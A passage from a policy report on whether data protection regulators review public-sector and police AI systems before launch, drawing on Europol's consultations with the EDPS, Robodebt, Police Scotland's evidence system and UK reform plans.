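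By early 2026, the government had accepted that the existing arrangements needed to change. In December 2025, the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar police technologies, including a single body to oversee them. In January 2026, the government's white paper on police reform announced Police.AI, a national center to help forces develop, test and adopt AI, and a public register of the tools they use, which the committee had also asked for. Neither document committed the government to compulsory certification by an independent body. Because Police.AI's task would be to spread AI through the police, it would have a stake in the tools it tested.

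## Two objections to prior review by a regulator

Some police officials want less review before launch because it takes up their time. Some civil liberties campaigners distrust review because they fear that a regulator who helps improve a system that should not exist also makes it look acceptable. Both objections apply to advisory opinions as well as vetoes.

### Europol's complaint

In 2025, Europol's deputy director, Jürgen Ebner, told Politico that criminals were having the "time of their lives" with AI while legal controls held the police back. According to Harici's *Europol seeks faster AI access to combat sophisticated criminals*, Ebner said that the required data protection and fundamental rights assessments can delay the use of AI by up to eight months. He argued that a faster procedure could make a difference where there is a "threat to life". Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*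 also quotes Europol as saying that consulting the EDPS "requires significant time and resources before deployment".

The argument has four steps:

1. Some police tools prevent serious harm, so people suffer while those tools wait.
2. The wait is long.
3. The duty to consult the regulator causes much of it.
4. The harm from waiting outweighs the harm that review prevents.

Some tools almost certainly prevent serious harm. Europol copied more than 60 million message exchanges from the encrypted phone network EncroChat, far more than its analysts could read. A model that found a message about a planned killing a month sooner could save a life. The claims about time are harder to assess.

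### What takes eight months

For police data, Article 90 of Regulation 2018/1725 gives the EDPS six weeks to send its advice, plus one month if the plan is complex. Even the longer period is less than a third of eight months. Under a 2022 reform of Europol's founding regulation, the EDPS cannot pause this deadline, and Europol may start if no advice arrives in time.

The remaining time must go mostly to work that Europol does before it submits a request or after it receives the advice. Ebner's figure covered the assessments as a whole, and Europol would have to assess high-risk processing even if the EDPS had no role. The agency has also started this work late. In 2021 it argued that its machine learning models for the EncroChat data did not need consultation. EDPS inspectors later found that Europol had written all the documents it supplied about the models' development after that work had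 stopped. An agency can do much of the assessment while it builds a model, but leaving it to the end adds those months to the project.

Still, prior review can add more time to a project than the legal deadline suggests. Officials may spend longer on a file because they know an outsider will read it, and they may discuss it with the regulator before they submit it. Following the advice can also take time. For one facial recognition product, the EDPS asked Europol to run a six-month pilot to find an acceptable accuracy threshold. The longest permitted review followed by such a pilot would take more than eight months, although Europol would be trying out the product for most of that time.

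Ebner's figure is therefore plausible as a total, but it does not show how much time Europol would save without consultation. Four dates for each project would answer most of that question: when Europol began its assessment, when it submitted the request, when the EDPS replied, and when officers first used the tool.

The "threat to life" argument also needs a distinction between approving a tool and using it. The EDPS's *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's solution* (2026) concerns a system for receiving reports of threats to life or safety. Consultation may delay the launch of such a system, but officers don't have to consult the EDPS about each later report. If Europol needs a new tool at once, the 2022 reform already lets it request consultation and start using the tool before the EDPS replies, provided the operation is particularly urgent and necessary to stop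 an immediate criminal threat or protect someone's vital interests.

### The Commission's proposal for Europol

In June 2026, the European Commission took up the complaint in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would replace Europol's founding regulation. It writes that consultation "can delay operational deployment of new capabilities", but its explanation gives no durations for past cases. It also cites an earlier evaluation of Europol's newer powers, which found that complex data protection processes slowed the use of new tools. The evaluation also found no evidence of negative effects on fundamental rights and attributed this to the safeguards, which is a reason to be careful about removing them.

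Article 108 of the proposal would give the EDPS eight weeks, with no extension. For a request sent on 1 March, the deadline would be 26 April, two weeks later than the current basic deadline and 16 days earlier than the extended one. The new time limit would therefore do little to shorten an eight-month delay.

The urgent procedure would change more. Europol could start processing after sending the EDPS only a description of the purpose and the kinds of data, and an initial risk assessment. It would then have four weeks to send the rest of the file, and would adjust the processing once the EDPS gave its advice. If the EDPS's eight-week deadline started only when the file was complete, a tool could run for 12 weeks before the EDPS had to answer. A recital would also exempt changes to existing tools, and their deployment in a particular operation, if they do not increase the risk. Europol would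 make the initial judgment of both urgency and risk.

In EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), the Protect Not Surveil coalition objected to the urgent procedure. It also criticised the transfer of some oversight to Europol's internal data protection officer, who in its view lacks independence and power. EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski supports a stronger Europol but asked for "robust safeguards and real oversight", according to Eunews.

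Better records could show how long consultation takes and how often it improves a tool, but not how much delay is acceptable. Suppose a new tool would help rescue two kidnapped people a month but would also place 50 innocent people a month under suspicion. A ten-week review that halved the errors would delay about five rescues, then spare 25 people a month. These figures are invented, but even if a police chief and a civil liberties lawyer agreed on the real ones, they could still disagree about how many wrongful suspicions a society should accept for an earlier rescue.

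### The fear of giving approval

The Canadian historian David Flaherty raised an early form of the opposite objection in *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Societies* (1989). He compared data protection in West Germany, Sweden, France, Canada and the United States, and warned that the new agencies could end up legitimizing surveillance. They might improve the handling of files and reassure the public while governments collected more and more data.

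The objection starts from a moral claim, that some systems are wrong however carefully officials run them. Someone who believes the state should never score benefit claimants for fraud will still reject the housing model if the ministry draws a fairer training sample. The objection also holds that consultation makes such systems harder for opponents to stop. A ministry that consults a regulator usually wants to know how to run its system lawfully, so the two discuss safeguards and retention periods. The ministry then adopts some of the advice and tells parliament that it has consulted the regulator.

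A data protection authority can ban unlawful processing, but it cannot forbid fraud scoring that parliament has lawfully authorised merely because its staff find it repugnant. The critics are right that such a ban has to come from lawmakers.

Researchers cannot easily test whether consultation makes bad systems more likely to survive, because nobody can observe the same system without the regulator. The effect probably depends largely on whether the regulator's opinion is published. Opponents of the French intelligence file Edvige could point to the CNIL's reservations, and their campaign succeeded. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, by contrast, a ministry could announce the consultation without mentioning the regulator's objections. A duty to publish the opinion would make objections much harder to hide, though a favorable opinion would still help the ministry.

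Flaherty still thought data protection laws needed specialised agencies to make them work, and he preferred Germany's advisers to Sweden's licensing board. He wanted agencies to inspect more and to resist new surveillance more firmly, and he later became the first Information and Privacy Commissioner of British Columbia. His book therefore supports making regulators more combative more than it supports ending prior consultation. The Protect Not Surveil coalition takes a similar position in practice, since it calls Europol a "rogue agency" but still wants the EDPS involved before Europol starts risky processing.

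### Bans in statute

Other campaigners want lawmakers to decide some cases in advance. In *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (September 2026), the British group Privacy International listed live biometric identification, sentiment analysis and behavioural prediction among the uses of AI that should be prohibited outright. A ban avoids the delay of reviewing each system, and it leaves a ministry with no regulator's opinion to cite in its defense.

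Banned uses are hard to define. It is unclear whether a ban on behavioural prediction would cover the housing model, which estimates whether a claim is fraudulent. The ban would either allow the biased version or also stop a corrected one that made fewer mistakes than the investigators it replaced. Exceptions also bring back case-by-case decisions, as they do with the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police.

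A ban works best for a use that people would reject even if the software made no errors. Whether to reject such a use is a judgment about values, which elected lawmakers are better placed to make than a regulator. If people object to errors or missing safeguards, a regulator can review each system and distinguish the good ones from the bad, whereas a ban stops both.

### Courts and inspection after launch

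Courts can stop a system that a government wants to keep, as a Dutch court did in 2020 with the fraud detection system SyRI. But someone has to sue first, and many people never learn that software selected them for investigation. A regulator can inspect a system without a lawsuit and can find problems that arose after launch. The housing model could have several such problems.

| Problem | Review before launch | Inspection after launch |
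|---|---|---|
| Investigators had concentrated on single parents, which skewed the training records | Can find it before any payment stops | Can find it, but after wrongful suspensions |
| The ministry has no legal power to suspend payments this way | Can find it before any payment stops | Can find it, but after wrongful suspensions |
| Officials gradually stop questioning the scores | Can only warn of it | Can measure how often officials disagree with a score |
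| New housing rules make the old training records misleading | Can only require monitoring | Can compare recent errors with those at launch |
| The ministry later uses the scores to choose families for home visits | Can see it only if the ministry already plans it | Can find the new use |

Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Suppose the model wrongly suspends support for 100 households a month at launch, and a change in the housing rules raises that to 150. If the change came six months before the next inspection, 300 more households would wrongly lose support. Prior review could not have found these additional errors because the rules had not yet changed.

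A new use can in principle lead to a new consultation, because the GDPR requires a deploying body to review its DPIA when the risk changes. But a ministry that sees home visits as a minor extension of its fraud work may not notice that the risk has changed. An inspector would not have to rely on the ministry's judgment.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a government can do before later checks stop it. The scheme used automated calculations, without machine learning, to look for overpaid welfare benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. People then had to disprove the alleged debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

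Averaging fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then received benefits while out of work for the other half, and reported every payment correctly. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those without work, and produce a debt the student did not owe.

Lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014 that calculating debts from averaged income did not fit the law. The government began a pilot in 2015 and expanded the automated scheme in 2016. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme for everyone else. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a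 test case in the Federal Court.

According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, but refunds could not undo years of fear and debt collection. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

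An independent reviewer could have found the main flaw before launch by asking for the legal basis or working through the case of one student with irregular earnings. But prior review might have failed if officials had withheld the lawyers' warning, as happened in 2017 when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent complaints body, investigated the scheme while it was running. The Royal Commission found that departments had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. A reviewer therefore needs the power to demand documents, and staff with enough time to examine them.

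The Ombudsman's report recommended improvements to the scheme without resolving whether it was lawful, and the government then cited the report in the scheme's defense. An investigation after launch thus lent approval to a bad system, which is what critics fear prior consultation will do. Replacing early review with later inspection would not remove that danger, and it would not have helped the Australians who received the first false debts.

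### British calls for legislation

Some British campaigners want binding rules partly because people are harmed while they wait for a court. On 3 September 2026, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published a paper by the human rights scholar Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott and called on the minister for AI to regulate public sector AI systems in line with human rights. A Labour, a Liberal Democrat and a Green MP supported the call. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* puts the UK's public spending on AI at a reported £3.35 billion across about 1,500 contracts. The group's director, Jim Killock, said there were no "effective and coherent mandatory rules" to make such systems respect human rights.

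The group argues that a court ruling against one system cannot deal with wider problems in the technology and its use. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat MP, added that members of the public should not have to find and challenge harmful systems themselves. Robodebt supports both points, since Carney's rulings helped the people who appealed but left the scheme running for everyone else. The group does not say in its announcement whether a regulator should have to see each system before launch.

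Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced an earlier and more specific bill in the House of Lords in September 2024. It proposed that public authorities complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they deploy a system that makes or supports decisions, and provided for an independent service to resolve disputes. The bill would put the Canadian approach into statute, but people could use the dispute service only after a decision had affected them.

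## Whether regulators are consulted at all

Regulators rarely see risky systems before launch under Article 36 of the GDPR, although the arguments over prior review assume that they do. The published counts of consultations are incomplete and mostly do not separate public bodies from companies, but the recent ones are very low.

### The 2020 survey

In 2020, two years after the GDPR took effect, the Polish data protection portal GDPR.pl asked regulators in EU countries and a few others how many requests for prior consultation they had received. *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020) reports the answers and compares some of them with the number of fines in each country.

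| Country | Requests for consultation | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | No advice given | 9 |

Relative to population, Finnish organisations had consulted their regulator more than 100 times as often as British ones. Risky uses of data are unlikely to be that much more common in Finland, so most of the gap probably comes from how each country applies the rule and what its regulator counts. For example, Finnish law requires some researchers who use health data to send the regulator their impact assessment 30 days before they start, and the Finnish figure may include these filings. The German figure may be too low, because most German data protection authorities belong to individual states and one authority's answer may not cover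 the others.

The Polish authority received its first request in October 2018 but gave no advice, because the file lacked required information and a valid power of attorney. A few later letters were titled "request for prior consultation" but only asked how the law applied to a particular situation. Like its Irish and Greek counterparts, the authority interprets the law as requiring consultation only when a high risk remains after safeguards are applied. Under that interpretation, regulators should expect few requests even if everyone obeys the law.

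Osiej and Czarnecki suspected that organisations avoided consulting regulators for fear of fines. The contrast between Finland and Germany fits that theory, but Britain, Latvia and Iceland had fewer fines than Finland and far fewer requests. Osiej and Czarnecki conceded that they had too little data to establish a cause. They reported from their own practice in Poland that managers were reluctant to approach an authority that seemed willing to impose fines, and they thought these managers were missing a chance to obtain a binding opinion that would protect them later. But the regulator's answer under Article 36 is only advice and gives no immunity, so the managers had better reasons for caution than Osiej and Czarnecki allowed.

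### Later counts

British organisations still rarely consult. In reply to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2023) counted 30 impact assessments submitted under Article 36(1) between 25 May 2018 and mid-October 2023. The most in any year was ten, and the fewest in a full year was three. The figures do not show how many came from public bodies, and they exclude police consultations about law enforcement data, which fall under section 65 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

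Some submissions do not lead to a consultation. The ICO tells organisations within ten days whether it has accepted their assessment. It received six assessments in 2022/23, but in another reply the ICO (2023) counted only four consultations that year about a high risk the organisation could not reduce. It refused to release the four assessments or their titles, because disclosing such information without lawful authority can be a criminal offence for its staff. This meant that a benefit claimant, for example, could not have found out from the ICO whether the welfare ministry was among the four.

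Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman opened 71 prior consultations in 2022, 23 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. Those 11 were among 13,284 new cases of all kinds, of which 7,152 were data breaches. The office introduced a new case management system in October 2023, which may explain part of the fall. The count does not separate public bodies from companies either.

The same office closed 249 consultations in 2022, so at least 178 of them had arrived in earlier years. Either many organisations had waited far longer than Article 36's 14-week limit, or staff had left old files open after answering them. If the delays were real, they may have discouraged organisations from consulting again.

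None of these counts measures what share of risky systems reaches a regulator. Six requests in a year could be six of the eight that the law required, or six of 600. To find out, a regulator could take a random sample of public bodies, read their impact assessments and check how many bodies recorded a high remaining risk but did not consult the regulator. It would also have to look for risky systems that nobody had assessed, and for assessments that rated the risk too low.

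### What regulators' staff told FRA

The FRA study cited earlier helps explain the low numbers. At most authorities, FRA separately interviewed three people: the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who handled complaints, investigations or penalties. It asked about their experiences and did not compile statistics, so the missing rate cannot be calculated from the study.

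Authorities told FRA that they received very few requests under Article 36. Interviewees said that organisations also carried out few impact assessments. In their view, even organisations that knew data could be risky often did not understand the risks or how to prevent them. The interviewees found this lack of knowledge especially striking in AI development. A welfare ministry that lacked this knowledge would leave the flaw in its housing model unreported because it had not looked for flaws, rather than to hide it.

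Some interviewees said that governments avoided consulting the authority out of fear or distrust. Several interviewees also met with mistrust and misunderstanding from governments about consulting it, although lawmakers accepted that consultation was important.

A better template or more training could help a ministry that doesn't understand its risks, but would do little about one that understands them and wants to keep the regulator away. FRA's study does not show which problem is more common, because its interviewees were all regulators, who had to infer why officials stayed away. The officials might have said they considered the risk low. Still, regulators gain little by reporting that public bodies distrust them, so their accounts are credible evidence that avoidance happens.

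A public body that skips consultation also has a good chance of going unnoticed. Many authorities told FRA that they were short of staff and had to put complaints ahead of other work. Some could not investigate risky uses of data on their own initiative. Claimants are unlikely to complain about a missing consultation because they usually cannot know whether one took place.

### The ministry's incentive

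Under Article 36, the people whose project would be delayed decide whether the remaining risk is high. Suppose the housing ministry uses the invented scale from earlier, on which a result of 9 or more counts as high, and rates the severity of a wrongful suspension at 4. If it rates the likelihood at 2, the result is 8 and the ministry may launch the project. A likelihood of 3 gives 12, and the ministry must wait at least until the regulator has had eight weeks to answer.

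The ministry can choose the lower rating without anyone lying. The officials who designed the safeguard probably believe in it, and there are no data yet on how well it works. Because a launch date has already been announced, they are more likely to question a rating of 3 than a rating of 2. Europol argued in 2021 that its models needed no consultation, even under a rule that did not depend solely on its own risk rating.

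When a ministry's own risk rating determines whether it must consult the regulator, the most careful public bodies may face the most scrutiny. A ministry that reports risks candidly gives the regulator evidence against its own system, while one that rates the same system as low-risk can launch at once and may never hear from the regulator.

### Police Scotland's evidence system

Correspondence released under freedom of information law shows how Police Scotland decided not to consult a regulator about the Digital Evidence Sharing Capability (DESC). Police and prosecutors use this cloud system to store and exchange video, photographs and other evidence. DESC is not an AI system, but the police had to decide whether to consult a regulator, as a ministry with a risky AI model would. Axon, an American supplier of police technology, provides DESC and runs it on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

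The ICO knew about the main risks before the launch. According to Computer Weekly's *Police Scotland did not consult ICO about high-risk cloud system*, the ICO warned the project's partners that these risks would breach several sections of the Data Protection Act 2018 if left unresolved. The article dates the warning to December 2023, but the order of events shows that it must have been December 2022.

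The police signed off their impact assessment on 19 January 2023, five days before the planned launch. It still listed two high risks, which the project had "accepted". One was that American authorities might use the US Cloud Act to demand evidence from the suppliers, even if the data were in Britain. The other was that the contract's terms might not bind Axon's subcontractors.

Police and ICO staff met on the same day. The ICO later wrote in an email that it had understood at the meeting that the police could reduce any remaining high risks. It had therefore agreed that the pilot could go ahead and that the police could send the assessment informally. The pilot began in Dundee on 24 January, using evidence from real cases.

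In April, nearly three months after the launch, the ICO asked the police about the two accepted risks. It reminded them that if they could not reduce a high risk, they had to consult it formally before starting. It also asked whether they had rated the Cloud Act risk correctly, since they considered a demand under the Act unlikely but potentially serious. Whether the police had to consult therefore depended partly on how they had combined their own ratings of likelihood and severity.

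The force's data protection officer replied that the police had considered a formal request but decided against it because safeguards were in place or planned "in the coming days", and because they were already in detailed contact with the ICO. One safeguard had already failed. The police had meant to keep a text-messaging subcontractor out of the pilot, but the system used it three times in the first week. The police learned of this at once from an alert and later blocked the function completely.

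The Scottish Police Authority, which oversees the force and was a partner in the project, took the Cloud Act risk more seriously. It did not upload fingerprint and DNA evidence to the pilot. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland Response to Information Notice* (2023), the authority thought that doing so might breach the rules on sending data abroad.

Informal contact let the police get the ICO's advice without the waiting period. Under section 65, a formal request would have given the ICO six weeks to answer before the pilot began. The ICO instead sent its advice on police use of the cloud in April 2024, more than 14 months after the launch, and stressed that the advice was not approval. The police had relied on British data centers as a safeguard, but by then, Computer Weekly reported, Microsoft had told the Scottish Police Authority that it could not guarantee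 that police data in its public cloud would stay in Britain.

The ICO shares responsibility for the outcome, because it had known about the risks since December and could have asked to see the signed assessment before the pilot started. The case shows that a public body can talk to its regulator regularly and still avoid the step that would make it wait. A single case does not show how often police forces do this, and the correspondence became public only because someone requested it.

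### A fine in Skellefteå

A Swedish case shows that failing to consult can have consequences, at least when the regulator hears about it. In 2018, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå used face recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The national data protection authority learned of the trial from the media and, in August 2019, fined the municipal board responsible for the school 200,000 kronor, then about €20,000.

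The board had relied on the pupils' consent, but the authority ruled that pupils depend too much on their school to consent freely. It also found that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively, and that the board had not assessed the risks adequately and should have consulted the authority before the trial.

The fine covered all these breaches, so it is unclear how much the authority would have imposed for the missing consultation alone. The authority also intervened only after the system had processed the pupils' faces. That harm was limited in a trial with 22 pupils, but if a welfare ministry used an unreviewed model on 500,000 households, a fine a year later would come too late to help many of them.

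### The British plan for voluntary consultation

In *Data* (2022), its response to a public consultation on data protection reform, the UK government wrote that it was "aware that compliance with Article 36 is low", but gave no figures. It planned to respond by abolishing the duty and letting organisations consult the ICO voluntarily. The ICO could then treat an earlier consultation as a mitigating factor in any enforcement action against the organisation.

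The government hoped this would lead to more open dialogue. Most respondents who answered the question agreed that organisations would probably come forward if it counted in their favor. Others expected organisations to remain reluctant, particularly about new or innovative ways of processing data. Many AI systems process data in such ways, so the plan might have been least effective in the cases that most needed review.

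Some evidence suggests that voluntary contact can work. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a significant increase between 2021 and 2025 in AI-related contacts with the multinational technology companies it supervises. These companies discuss products with the regulator before launching them in Europe, which gives it a chance to influence the design. But they deal with the same regulator repeatedly and have a commercial reason to avoid trouble after a launch. A welfare ministry has less reason to consult voluntarily, because it builds fewer systems and its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

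A smaller penalty is also a weak reward if penalties are rare. Consulting lowers the expected fine only if:

chance of a fine after consulting × (1 − discount) < chance of a fine without consulting

Suppose the housing ministry has a 2 percent chance of a £1 million fine if it doesn't consult the ICO, an expected fine of £20,000. The ICO offers a 30 percent discount for consulting. If showing the ICO the file raises the chance of a fine to 5 percent, the expected fine rises to £35,000 despite the discount. If the ministry uses the ICO's advice to repair the model and the chance falls to 1 percent, the expected fine drops to £7,000. These figures are invented, but they show that the ministry benefits mainly from fixing the system. A ministry that already doubts its model, or does not intend to change it, would have little reason to consult.

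The chance of a fine in Britain is small. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, counted two fines under the UK GDPR that year, compared with more than 200 each in Germany and Spain. The ICO issued no enforcement notices under that law, and the number of outcomes that led to a reprimand fell from 31 to nine. Complaints were also a slow way to uncover problems. Erdos reports that the share of complainants who received no response within three months rose from about 15 percent to 70 percent.

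Low compliance did not by itself justify the government's plan. If organisations don't consult because they underestimate their risks, a voluntary scheme gives them no new reason to reassess those risks. If they fear the ICO's enforcement powers, a discount may reassure some of them, but the ICO would still have those powers. Abolishing the duty would have ended non-compliance only in a formal sense, because an organisation that launched a high-risk system without consulting would no longer have broken that rule.

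The plan went into a data protection bill in July 2022 and into a second version in March 2023. That version lapsed in May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. The next government's Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, did not revive the plan. Article 36(1) in the consolidated British text, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, still provides that an organisation "shall consult" the Commissioner, but the organisation's own rating determines whether the duty applies, which makes it easy to avoid.

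### Triggers that leave less to the ministry

Lawmakers could make consultation depend on facts that outsiders can check. The table compares several triggers for consultation as they might apply to the housing model. Some exist only for police forces or in other countries.

| Trigger | What the ministry decides | How it could still avoid review |
|---|---|---|
| High remaining risk, as in Article 36(1) | Whether its safeguards are good enough | Rate the risk as low |
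| High-risk type of processing, as in the EU's police directive | Whether the model belongs to such a type | Argue that the method is routine |
| A list published by the regulator | Whether the model fits an entry | Describe the model as something else |
| A new system that uses certain data, as in Alberta's filing duty for health records | Whether the system is new and uses those data | Call it an update to an old system |
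| A draft law, as in Article 36(4) | Whether it needs new legislation | Rely on existing powers |

Finland offers a rough comparison between a self-rated trigger for consultation and one based on a visible event. In 2024, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman opened 11 prior consultations and issued more than 50 opinions on draft laws and other policy proposals. A ministry cannot easily keep a bill from the regulator, because other ministries and parliament will see it too. The number of opinions also depends on how many bills the government writes, so the comparison does not measure compliance. But the same small office does hear from the government often when the occasion for asking is public.

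A list of uses that require consultation would bring some of that visibility to individual systems. If it included "software that scores benefit claims for fraud", the housing ministry would have to consult the regulator even if it trusted its own safeguards, and a journalist who learned of the model could check whether it had done so. The regulator would receive the file even if the ministry had not discovered the skewed records.

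A list of high-impact uses can fail if agencies can exempt their own systems, as the American experience shows. The OMB memo lists uses that count as high-impact by default, but agencies may exempt particular systems, and they exempted 110. A European list would have the same weakness if a ministry could exempt its model by arguing that an official makes the final decision. If exceptions are necessary, the regulator should decide on them, because the ministry has a stake in the outcome.

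Any list will also miss uses that nobody foresaw when the regulator wrote it. The EU's police directive deals with this by keeping the self-rated trigger alongside the list. Using both triggers in Article 36 would catch more systems than using either alone.

More filings would mean more work for authorities that already struggle with complaints. A regulator could limit this work by sorting files quickly, much as the ICO takes ten days to decide whether to accept an assessment for consultation. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 listed systems arrive in a year, and each takes half a day to sort and 15 days to review fully. Reviewing all 200 would take 3,000 working days. Sorting them all and fully reviewing the 30 most worrying would take 550 days, a year's work for about two and a half full-time staff. However, someone sorting files in a hurry could miss the housing model.

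## Whether advice changes what is deployed

No reliable figure exists for how often public bodies follow a regulator's advice on a planned AI system. In a handful of cases, documents show both the advice and what the deploying body did next. Europol provides the longest series of these because it consults its regulator unusually often. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts eight opinions on requests from Europol in one year, while the ICO's six assessments in 2022/23 covered the whole of the UK. Europol's rule requires consultation in a wider range of circumstances, so the difference does not prove that Europol is more conscientious.

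### Europol's first machine learning models

In 2020 Europol planned to train seven models on the EncroChat messages and run them once over the whole dataset, so that analysts would have fewer messages to read. In October it asked the EDPS informally whether the plan needed a formal consultation, and EDPS staff replied in November that it did. When Europol still resisted, the EDPS opened the procedure itself, according to Computer Weekly.

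Europol also changed its position on safeguards. In November it told the EDPS that it was writing a policy on using operational data in data science. In January 2021 it said it did not intend to adopt one, because it did not regard training a model as a separate operation.

On 5 March 2021 the EDPS answered that it could not tell from the file whether the models would comply with the law. It also had doubts about the legal basis, because Europol could use a finished model to analyse evidence, but it was less clear that adjusting a model on that evidence counted as support for a criminal investigation. The EDPS asked for procedures to find and limit bias, and for labels on the models' output so that staff could trace a mistake through Europol's other databases.

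The opinion contained no ban, but Europol stopped all machine learning on personal data. Europol's *DPO Annual Report 2021*, on the work of its data protection officer, links the halt to the EDPS's observations. Another version of Computer Weekly's investigation dates the halt to February, after the EDPS had signaled closer monitoring but before it gave its opinion. On either date, the regulator was already involved when Europol stopped.

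In September 2021, shortly before an inspection, Europol asked whether it could resume training. EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski replied that he wanted to understand the safeguards "before agreeing to the processing". Prior consultation did not require his agreement, but Europol had reasons to ask for it. The EDPS had admonished the agency a year earlier over its handling of large datasets. Europol records that its management board discussed the matter at every meeting in 2021, particularly how an order to destroy the data would affect police operations.

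The inspection also let the EDPS check what Europol had written in the consultation, which it could not have done from the file alone. In February, Europol had assured the EDPS that strict safeguards dealt with bias in the training data. The inspectors found that Europol had not considered the risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy, and had written its records only afterwards.

Europol later wrote a policy, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), dated 11 June, three months after the opinion. The policy is weaker evidence of change than the halt, because staff can ignore it.

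The consultation stopped the project, and the seven models never went into operational use. It did not keep machine learning out of Europol, however. In June 2022, EU lawmakers expanded the agency's mandate to develop and use AI, which removed part of the legal doubt.

In a published access request, *EDPS inspection Europol Encrochat SkyECC #2*, Berthélémy (2023) asked the EDPS for its report on the 2021 inspection. The EDPS released a copy without the findings, recommendations and required actions, arguing that disclosure could create distrust in the inspected body and hinder cooperation. Computer Weekly and its partners published some of the findings in November 2025, more than four years after the inspection.

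### Child abuse reports and face recognition

Europol's first AI system in regular use, EU Cares, started in October 2023. It downloads reports of suspected child sexual abuse material from an American clearing house, compares them with Europol's databases and forwards them to national police. The EDPS concluded that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automating this work. For example, a report could point to an innocent person whose social media account had been stolen.

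According to Computer Weekly, Europol agreed to mark suspect data as unconfirmed, add alerts for anomalies and improve the removal of withdrawn reports. By January 2025 the system had sent 780,000 referrals. Europol has published no error rate, so it is hard to judge how much the changes helped. German police found that 48.3 percent of the reports they received directly from the clearing house in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. But those reports had not passed through EU Cares, and a report can be legally irrelevant without naming the wrong person.

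In October 2023 Europol also consulted the EDPS about NeoFace Watch, a face recognition product from the Japanese company NEC. The software compares a new picture with the faces Europol has stored and lists up to 50 candidates. If a trained analyst finds a likely match on the list, a biometrics expert examines the whole list again without knowing which face the analyst chose. If the two disagree, a third reviewer decides.

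The EDPS replied in December 2023, warning that always showing the maximum number of candidates, with no minimum match score, risked breaching the rule that Europol may use biometric data only where strictly necessary and proportionate. During the six-month pilot, Europol was to record the score and rank of every useful lead, then use the results to choose a minimum score or a cap on the number of candidates, such as 20.

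The EDPS also asked Europol for evidence that the software was accurate for children under 12, or to exclude those children if it had none. Its other technical requests were to move the pictures in Europol's older face recognition system to the new one, under the same quality standards, and to delete expired images completely as soon as possible.

Europol excluded children under 12. It told Computer Weekly that it uses the software in a unit that works on child sexual exploitation. Some victims in those cases are likely to be under 12, so the exclusion was a real concession. Europol signed its contract with NEC in October 2024, ten months after the opinion.

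Two months after the EDPS issued its opinion, Wiewiórowski (2024), in *14th meeting of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol*, told national and European parliamentarians about the pilot and the request concerning young children. A year later, Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*, said he had avoided giving biometrics blanket approval but thought that linking different sources of child abuse material would pass the necessity test. He did not say in either speech whether Europol had set a threshold or a cap.

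### The machine learning toolbox

By 2025 Europol was again consulting the EDPS about models for police data. According to the EDPS's *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2 May 2025), Europol asked about developing new models and about using existing ones to categorise personal data it had not yet sorted. Such data may concern suspects, victims or people with no link to a crime.

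The EDPS explained which legal basis applied to data from investigations and which to data from open sources, and confirmed that the special rules lawmakers had introduced in 2022 governed the unsorted data. In 2021, the lack of a clear basis for training had helped halt the work, but four years later the EDPS was advising on how to carry out such work under the new law. There is no public account of what Europol changed in the toolbox as a result, so this opinion cannot be classed as either followed or ignored.

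A legal objection can also delay a protective tool. Another consultation that year concerned software Europol wanted for finding faces in images and videos and automatically blurring those of minors. It was unclear which rules applied to fine-tuning the model on open-source data, so Europol paused the consultation and planned to submit a revised impact assessment.

Europol did follow advice on fingerprint searches in the EU's visa database. When it later consulted the EDPS about searching the system that records border entries and exits, the EDPS commended it for applying that advice in its new risk assessment. An agency that consults often can apply advice from one project to the next, while a welfare ministry with one fraud model cannot. But the praise concerned Europol's documents and procedures, and the 2021 assurances had also been better in writing than in practice.

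### The inspection of July 2025

On 2 and 3 July 2025, EDPS inspectors visited Europol, partly to check whether its face recognition system followed the December 2023 advice. The table combines their published findings with Computer Weekly's report on children under 12.

| Advice of December 2023 | Situation by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Exclude children under 12 unless there is evidence of accuracy | Europol had excluded them |
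| Run a pilot, then set a match threshold or a cap on candidates | Every search still returned 50 candidates |
| Move old pictures to the new system under the same quality standards | Many pictures had not moved, and both systems were in use |
| Delete expired images completely as soon as possible | Europol could not produce the deletion records |

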